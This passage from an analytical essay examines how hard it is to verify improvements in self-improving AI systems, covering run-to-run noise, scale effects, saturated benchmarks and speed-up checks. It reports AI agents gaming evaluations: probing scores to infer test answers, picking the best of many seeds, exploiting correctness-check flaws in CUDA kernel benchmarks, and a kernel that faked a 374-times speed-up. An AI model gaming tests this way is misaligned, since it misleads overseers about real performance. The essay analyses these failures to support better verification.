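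A self-improving system may be more likely to make the opposite mistake, because earlier rounds have chosen hyperparameters that suit the current version, and a candidate that inherits them may look worse than it is. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) deliberately accepted this risk. They rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, and trained nearly all of them with the same hyperparameters, keeping either model size or computation roughly constant. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the number of successes at about five out of more than 40.

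Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change shouldn't need special settings. To see whether tuning could rescue a change that had failed, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

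Most of the changes that did help were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that the researchers used for the comparison. So some of the changes that failed may work in their inventors' code but not in other people's. A self-improving system mostly avoids this problem because it can test a change in the code where it will use it.

### Noise between runs

Many developers test models' mathematical reasoning on the AIME, an American high-school competition. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by over three percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each. On small tests like the AIME, scores varied by 5 to 15 points depending on the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Running the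 same model on a different computer cluster changed its average score by up to 8 points.

They then retested published models on the same hardware and software, with the best settings for each model and ten runs on the smallest tests. Seven of these were versions of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Only DeepScaleR clearly improved across several tests. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME, up from the original model's 28.7%. The developers of three others had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the retest those models gained only 0.2 to 2.6 points on that exam. Two more improved on the 2024 problems but not significantly on the 2025 ones, which suggests that they had adapted to the older test.

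A method that showed no gain in these retests may still work. Scores varied so much that comparing ten runs of one model with ten of another would miss a real five-point gain on the AIME about half the time.

Other kinds of improvement held up well. Training on worked solutions from stronger models raised the score of one model with 7 billion weights from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 problems and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 ones. Reinforcement learning also produced real gains in models that had not already been trained this way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had been, so the easiest gains were probably gone. If that is the reason, more of a self-improving system's claimed gains should turn out to be false as it gets better.

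Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes to the Transformer, most of them newer than those in Narang and colleagues' set, in models with 1.2 billion weights. All the models had the same training data and, apart from method-specific settings, the same hyperparameters. Before judging any changes, the researchers measured the noise by running the unmodified design three times. Its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Given that noise, six changes looked better than the unmodified design, seven made no clear difference, and six looked worse.

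With 19 changes, some could have stood out by luck, so the researchers also applied a stricter test. Only two improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 points, passed it. The true number of improvements could be higher or lower, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

### Gains that disappear at larger scale

Developers usually try ideas on small models first because large ones take longer to train, but gains can shrink as models grow. Even when AdamW and the other optimizers were all well tuned, the best speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A 1.1-times speed-up cuts training by about 9%, compared with 50% for a twofold speed-up. The larger models trained with the other optimizers also did no better on benchmarks than those trained with AdamW.

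Wen and colleagues extrapolate this trend to predict that Muon, the best optimizer in most of their smaller tests, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, though they didn't train a model that large. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger Chinese model, chose a version of Muon, so at least one team thought it was worthwhile at that scale.

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their comparison using models with 3 billion weights. Models with HybridNorm, one of the two changes that had passed the strict test, failed to train. The researchers tried three seeds, and the calculation broke down at about the same point each time. Different hyperparameters might have prevented this, but there had been no sign of the problem in the smaller model.

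The seven other promising changes tested at this size all scored higher than the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Five of the seven had looked better in the smaller models, but only one had passed the strict test. The change that scored highest at 3 billion weights had been within the noise at 1.2 billion. All seven were compared with a single baseline run, so a baseline that scored low by chance would have made every change look good. But if the noise was similar at both sizes, chance alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. If the gains were real, applying the strict test at the smaller size would have rejected several useful changes and accepted one that didn't work in the larger model.

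A test run of a model with 1.2 billion weights took one machine about 16 hours, while a run with 3 billion took two machines about three days. The larger model was two and a half times the size but needed roughly nine times as much machine time, partly because the larger runs could use more data.

A quick measure can also understate a failure. One change replaced part of the Transformer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word affects the others. The modified model's prediction error was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its benchmark average was 16 points lower. A loop that checked only prediction error, as Karpathy's did, would have recorded the change as only slightly worse.

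Small tests can underestimate a change too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much computing Transformers and LSTMs needed to reach the same prediction error. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the computing budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced it. Tests on tiny models alone would have shown that the Transformer was better, but not by enough to suggest that it would replace almost every other design.

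### Improvements found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, some of which were wrong. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed, from 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher to 100% if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

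Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison was uneven because the agents had far more time, could invent new methods and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the highest-scoring one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tactics.

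The agents' best idea also worked on new sets of math and coding problems, so it wasn't merely a product of luck or cheating. A second idea worked on math but failed on coding. The researchers then took an idea that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic acknowledges that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of that scale.

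It was one attempt with one idea, so it can't show how often such ideas fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the attempt failed partly because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model to state its preferences. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

A follow-up project used stricter checks and got better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small models. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on three tests of general ability.

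For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the unmodified model on a hidden benchmark, and the gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on just one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over, so checking methods on more than one benchmark seems to have mattered. The scores on the agents' own benchmarks are somewhat inflated because each winner was the best of about 150 methods (the optimizer's curse). An unmodified model is also easier to beat than the best existing method.

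Anthropic also tried the approach on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 methods on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Nobody has checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether it damaged abilities outside the tests. But the result shows that agents can find changes that work on a large model when they test them on that model.

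### How much false improvements slow the loop

Suppose a system tests 1,000 possible changes to itself, and 10% of them are real improvements. The test detects 80% of real improvements (its power) and has a false positive rate of 5%.

1. Of the 100 ideas that work, 80 pass.
2. Of the 900 that don't, 45 pass.
3. The system adopts 125 ideas, of which 80, or 64%, are real improvements.

Even with a 5% error rate, more than a third of the adopted changes are not real improvements, because there were nine times as many bad ideas as good ones. That share depends heavily on the quality of the ideas and the test. The last column of the table represents a badly flawed test, such as one with an undertuned baseline.

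| Ideas that work | Ideas tested per real improvement adopted | Adopted ideas that are real (5% false positives) | Adopted ideas that are real (30% false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 87% | 53% |
| 10% | 12.5 | 64% | 23% |
| 2% | 62.5 | 25% | 5% |

A low success rate slows the loop because the system has to test more ideas for each real improvement, and a larger share of the improvements it adopts are false. If the 45 false improvements in the example have no effect, the system still makes 80% of the progress it would have made with a perfect test. If each does as much harm as a real improvement does good, it makes only 35%.

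A second, independent test of the 125 accepted ideas would keep 64 real improvements and about two false ones. This would require only 12.5% more tests and would raise net progress in the harmful case from 35% to about 62%.

But repeating tests helps only against noise. Repeating a comparison with an undertuned baseline repeats the mistake, and testing another small model won't reveal a failure that happens only in large ones. If each second test needs a larger model and nine times as much computing, retesting 125 ideas takes more computing than the original 1,000 tests. Testing the changes in bundles would reduce the amount of computing needed.

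The share of published improvements that are real seems to be lower than the 64% in the example. If only about five of 40 claims were real, as in the Transformer comparison, then either the ideas or the tests must have been much worse than the example assumes. The same test would give that result only if fewer than 1% of ideas worked. If 10% of ideas worked, the false positive rate would have to be about 60%. Bad tests seem the more likely explanation, because an undertuned baseline can produce a large false gain. However, some of the changes that failed in the comparison probably did work in their original setting.

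These rates don't apply directly to a self-improving system, which can test changes in its own code, repeat a doubtful result and avoid the pressure to publish. It will also propose different ideas. The example's 10% is a guess, although it falls within the range from Hu and Tang's experiments, where 4% to 39% of later rewrites helped.

### Why the field advanced anyway

Machine learning improved enormously during years when most retested claims failed. This is good evidence that frequently accepting false claims doesn't stop progress. It doesn't show that checking is easy, because that depends on where the progress came from.

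Gundlach and colleagues examined an estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of the gain, they removed individual innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM improved efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

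The move from LSTMs to Transformers had a much larger effect as computing budgets grew. So did Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023, and these two changes explain about 1,300-fold of it, or about 10 of nearly 12 doublings.

That helps explain how the field could tolerate so many false claims. A few very large gains mattered more than hundreds of doubtful small ones, and a large gain takes few trials to confirm. The estimate is uncertain, because the researchers' largest Transformer had 29 million weights and they had to extrapolate to training runs that used much more compute. Their experiments also leave out better training data and the reasoning methods that came after 2023.

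New ideas also had to pass a second check, because other people had to choose to use them. Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested never became common. Two that helped, the SwiGLU activation function and a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside a network in range, are now standard in many language models. False claims wasted the effort of people who tried them, but most didn't make it into the next generation of models. A self-improving system could get similar protection by retesting accepted changes later.

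Automatic scoring helped too. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI progress has been fast but uneven partly because developers can train systems directly on the measures they use to evaluate them. A field with quick tests can make progress even when few ideas work. If one idea in ten worked and the test was as good as in the example, Karpathy's 700 experiments would have produced 56 real improvements and about 32 false ones in two days.

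The reply is weaker when it attributes all this progress to better ideas. The computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the largest algorithmic gains depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with a small, fixed amount of computing, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the decade. The apparent pace also depends on which model is the baseline. They project that the advantage of one modern type of Transformer over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as the amount of computing increases, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2.

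If future breakthroughs also depend on scale, a self-improving system can't find them all through quick experiments. Some might make little difference to a small model, or even harm it, so a check that relied on small models would reject them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute. A system could then discover an excellent algorithm but measure no gain from it until it had more training compute.

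## Which abilities are cheap to test, and why tests get harder as systems improve

How much work it takes to check an upgrade depends on which ability it is supposed to improve, as well as on the size of the model. A developer can measure in seconds whether a piece of code runs faster, but may need months to find out whether a model has become better at choosing research projects. If quick checks cover most of the abilities that make AI better at building AI, testing won't slow recursive self-improvement much.

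### Four kinds of check

Chen and colleagues rank the checks that self-improving systems use by how reliable they are. The check that needs the fewest resources to run is also the least reliable.

| Check, from most to least reliable | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Checking a proof is quick, but writing it and deciding what to prove can take a long time | The proven statement may not be the one that matters |
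| Running code against tests | Usually little computing, once somebody has written the tests | Code can pass the tests and fail elsewhere |
| Trained judge | A run of the judging model for each answer | The judge has biases, and a system can learn to exploit them |
| The system's own opinion | Almost nothing | The system may be confident about its mistakes |

The less reliable checks cover more tasks. A proof checker can't grade a short story, but a language model can generate a rating for anything. In early research on models as judges, their ratings matched human judgments about 80% of the time, but the models tended to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they had written themselves.

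Random errors by a judge increase the number of trials needed to compare two systems. If a judge picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time, the better system's measured lead shrinks by 40%, so confirming it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons. Training a system hard to score well with a judge raises the true quality of its answers at first, then lowers it.

A system's own opinion is an even worse test. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, because the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new information again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed rather than how good they were, but it suggests that a loop may need only occasional outside checks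 to avoid repeating itself.

### Do self-improving systems appear where checking is easy?

Chen and colleagues describe the link between reliable checks and successful self-improvement as a pattern they noticed, not a law they measured. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, tried to measure it with the 22-domain comparison behind their MetaRSI system. They placed each domain on a ladder with five rungs:

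1. Tests that a computer can run, or answers it can match exactly.
2. Simulation.
3. Reproducing a published result.
4. An experiment with laboratory instruments.
5. An expert's judgment, with no right answer to compare it with.

Of the 55 self-improvement loops counted, 53 were on the first three rungs. All 33 loops added to the count in August 2026 were on the first two. Models score between 68% and 81% on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, about as high as in some fields with many loops. Yet these five fields have only one loop between them, a narrow system for classifying criminal charges.

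The paper concludes that loops "track verification format, not capability". Its figures support a link to verification format better than they rule out a link to capability. Among the 17 domains with a suitable ability score, the correlation between ability and the number of loops was 0.64. After the researchers adjusted for checkability, it fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. But with so few domains, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.77, so ability could have no separate effect or a strong one.

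The ability scores are also poor measures of practical skill. On six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on recalling facts. Measuring ability inaccurately tends to make it look less important than it is. A count of published loops also shows where researchers chose to build them, which may differ from where loops would work.

The tasks in AI development fall on different rungs. Writing faster training code is on the first, reproducing machine learning research is on the third, and deciding what to research is closer to the fifth.

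### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

A benchmark gives less information once the best systems solve nearly all of it. Suppose an upgrade halves the number of tasks that a system fails and breaks nothing that used to work. If the old score was 50%, the upgrade raises it by 25 points, and the paired test that Sun and colleagues analyzed needs about 25 tasks to confirm the improvement. If the old score was 98%, the upgrade raises it by only one point, and the test needs about 620 tasks.

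Several demanding tests are already near their maximum scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Even a far more capable successor could gain at most two percentage points on either test.

A benchmark can also become unreliable before anyone solves it. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that Wang and colleagues used to test their self-improving agents, was no longer useful. Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training can cause false acceptances, and the faulty tests can cause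 false rejections.

A ceiling also makes it hard to tell whether a loop is slowing down. Tan and colleagues had six leading models improve their own harnesses over three rounds, using a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3, but the gains shrank from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2. This was partly because fewer failures remained to fix, but the share of remaining failures that the models fixed also fell each round, from over a third to 22% and then 12%. The scores don't show whether the loop was running out of useful changes or the last tasks were unusually hard or had faulty tests.

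### Tasks that take a person a week

Developers can replace a saturated benchmark with longer tasks, but these take more work to build and run. The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by how long a task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an estimate instead.
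2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent works. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

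In early 2026 models began to outgrow these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That model's result therefore means little more than "at least 16 hours". If an upgrade had doubled its horizon, the test might not have shown the change clearly.

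In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information Anthropic supplied. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Mythos 5.1 mainly from such information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. An outside tester has less access than a developer, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had trouble measuring its own models.

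On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements that added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So METR extended its measurements well past 16 hours within about six months, though most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

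Timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take 3,600 hours if each attempt lasted 40 hours. That is nearly two years of full-time work for one person. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more capable people for the harder tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes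 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

A developer can decide whether to adopt an upgrade without knowing how long the test tasks take people, because it only needs to know whether the new version completes more of them than the current one. It still has to create tasks that neither version always solves, and run both versions on them to the end. Comparisons with people matter for forecasting and judging risk.

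### Work without a quick score

METR's new tasks also included work that a computer can't score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged them. No design was good enough for the staff to use, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports. But Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR had too few of these tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

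Judging research ideas has the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which models predict expert reviewers' judgments of how sound 1,099 research proposals are. All 12 leading models tested tended to be too optimistic. Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with reviewers, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed. Finding out for certain requires doing the research. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can come up with a good question or notice that an old one is no longer worth answering.

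A self-improving system could therefore improve mainly at what it can test quickly. There are signs of this already. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general ability.

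Many quick experiments can partly make up for poor judgment about what to research, but not when each idea needs a large training run.

### How stronger AI could make testing easier

AI may reduce the work of testing as fast as harder tests add to it. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day in parallel, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because its staff also have to set up the model, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. AI already flags suspicious runs for people to review, and better AI could take over more of these jobs.

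Newer, more capable models can also finish a test faster. In OpenAI's simulations of a computer-use benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

This may not be enough if tests have to keep up with the longest tasks a model can do. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those tasks get about ten times longer each year, so agents would have to get ten times faster each year to keep test times from growing. Running tasks in parallel uses just as much computing, and the test still takes at least as long as its longest task.

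A stronger model can also find mistakes in a benchmark's answers, because it solves problems that the people who wrote the answers got wrong. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 95%, and a score of 99% suggests that the model has memorized the errors. Correcting the answers makes an old benchmark more accurate but no harder. AI can write new tasks where a computer can check the solution. METR's results suggest that models aren't yet good enough to write tests of research judgment, though a year of similar progress could change that. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a system that improves its own tests will make them more accurate or compound their biases.

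The best way to avoid long tests may be to use short tasks in place of long ones. Fithian's results offer some support for this, because for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI rises fairly regularly with the logarithm of human time. A developer could then use a model's results on two-hour tasks to estimate how it would do on ten-hour tasks of the same kind. To check an upgrade, these estimates only have to rank the old and new versions correctly.

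Proxies work less well when the real task is of a different kind from the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used METR's chart to estimate the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate, then compared the estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. The estimated task length was 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. Part of the difference may arise because METR's figures represent the time needed by someone new to a project, who might take hours on a job that an experienced employee finishes in minutes.

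That would matter little to a gate if both measures rose together, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the estimates implied. If Naam is right, benchmark gains overstated how much new models improved at everyday work in an AI company, and a developer would have had to measure performance on that work to know the real gain.

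## Speed-ups and extra copies as upgrades that need little checking

Some upgrades avoid these problems because they don't change a system's abilities. If a developer rewrites the software that runs a model so that the model gives the same answers in half the time, it is as competent as before. A second copy of the model on another machine is also just as competent. Upgrades like these could let an AI do much more research without anyone having to invent harder tests for it.

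### Comparing outputs

A developer checks a speed-up by running the old and new programs on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and timing both. The old program's outputs serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to write or grade tasks, and the comparison is no harder for a capable model than for a weak one.

It also takes far fewer trials than measuring a gain in ability, because one clear mismatch is enough to reject the new program. If the new program is wrong on a fraction *f* of inputs, the chance that *n* random inputs all miss the fault is

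$$(1-f)^n\approx e^{-fn}.$$

About 3/*f* matching outputs therefore rule out an error rate of *f* with 95% confidence. For an error rate of 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 inputs. In the earlier calculation, confirming a 0.1-point gain in ability took about 620,000 tasks, even when the two versions disagreed on only 10% of them. But the 3,000 inputs don't cover unusual inputs that the developer didn't sample, which are often where a rewritten program fails.

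### How large the speed-ups are

In a speed test that Anthropic repeats, the model rewrites training code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. A skilled person can reach 4 times in several hours.

Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparisons between models and with the human researcher more informative. The code behind a large commercial training run has less waste to remove, because engineers have already worked on it.

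AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has worked on code of that kind. It uses Gemini models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divided a large matrix multiplication into blocks, so the mathematics stayed the same.

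The difference between 23% and 1% is an example of Amdahl's law. If a part that takes up a share *f* of the running time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Google's two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

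AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable for the job, so a bad rule could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to an unsuitable machine. Google tested the rule in a simulator before using it everywhere.

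Some newer gains outside Google are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, sped up the training and use of its molecular models about fourfold. Klarna's model also improved in quality, so this wasn't an exact speed-up, and somebody had to measure the quality separately. At Google, the agent took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months.

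Kernels for new model designs also seem to have room for improvement. *CAKE* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a kernel about twice as fast as the official one, without seeing the official code. The agent also cut 18 to 23% from the running time of a kernel that engineers had already optimized.

### Fast programs that give wrong answers

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user had examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. The agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance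 Gains*, Sakana apologized and said the agent had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks.

The company then studied how much the exploitable tasks affected the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks but only 1.49 times without the exploitable ones. Some kernels that passed the benchmark's checks had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

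Newer models found similar shortcuts. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel returned any input of the same shape unchanged. It passed with a speed-up of 374 times. Multiplying the test inputs by −1 is enough to expose the trick.

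The benchmark's baseline was also slower than it needed to be, because it ran PyTorch without a faster arithmetic mode that developers can turn on with one line of code. After the researchers turned it on and added more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, so its correct kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's. The models had five separate attempts at each problem and no chance to revise, so an agent that tests and rewrites its code would probably do better.

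A search for the fastest program that passes a test is likely to find any gap in the test, because skipping work is the easiest way to save time. This is a more severe version of the optimizer's curse, in which the programs that appear fastest are also the most suspect.

Weak tests can let faults through even when no system is looking for shortcuts. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, retested 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system's tests had accepted and found that 39.5% were wrong in ways that rounding couldn't explain. Most of these returned an ordinary number where the right answer was infinity or undefined, which can hide a failure during training. Some of the kernels may never have been intended to handle such inputs. Without the check for this error, the share is 8.7%, or 42.9% if every other kind of violation is counted, including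 some that depend on how much rounding error is acceptable.

Better tests don't have to be slow. KernelBench tests a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a test that varies the inputs and compares the outputs with a more precise calculation. That test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones, though the researchers had planted the faults.

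A proof that two programs always give the same output would cover every input, but the tools for producing such proofs are still limited. According to *LARK* (2026), one recent tool works only for kernels that calculate each output element separately, and people must prepare each one by hand. Rounding is another difficulty. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports faulty kernels that passed both ordinary tests and checks that treat computer arithmetic as exact.

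### Speed-ups that change the answers slightly

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and storing fewer digits makes calculations faster. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a program that keeps adding 1 never gets past 2,048. In the usual 32-bit format, the same thing happens at about 16.8 million. Even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a test that required identical outputs would reject many harmless speed-ups. Developers therefore accept small differences, up to a limit they have to choose.

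The faster, approximate arithmetic in the KernelBench comparison makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, with a negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks. But an approximate version of a model can't be assumed to be as competent as the original, so the developer has to show that it isn't meaningfully worse at its tasks. Ruling out a loss of a given size takes as many trials as confirming a gain of that size. Several approximations in a row can also add up to a substantial loss, like the series of slightly worse drugs in bio-creep.

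In August and September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers although the model's weights hadn't changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces two of them to code meant to improve how the model generates text:

- A misconfigured speed optimization on Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.
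- Another bug affected the step that chooses the next word. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable words. On TPUs, a fault in the compiler sometimes made it drop the most probable word of all. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the cause.

The third bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, when it began on August 5, and Anthropic didn't correct the routing until September 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

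Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. General tests of ability are also poor at detecting rare faults. Suppose half of the misrouted requests, which made up 0.8% of the total, had produced a wrong answer, lowering the average score by 0.4 percentage points. If the healthy and faulty systems scored differently on 10% of tasks, detecting the drop would have taken about 39,000 tasks. A test on correctly configured servers would never have found the routing error, however many tasks it included. Anthropic has since begun running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

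Directly comparing each component's output might have found the compiler fault sooner. A commenter quoted by InfoQ criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on single parts of a program. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a slight loss of speed.

Better tests and reviews didn't prevent a similar mistake in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on March 26 to save time and money when users returned to a coding session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

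These incidents lasted days or weeks, and developers could undo the changes once they understood the problem. Such incidents slow self-improvement only modestly if they are rare. A system that made hundreds of such changes a week would need much better comparisons than the ones that missed these bugs.

### What extra copies add

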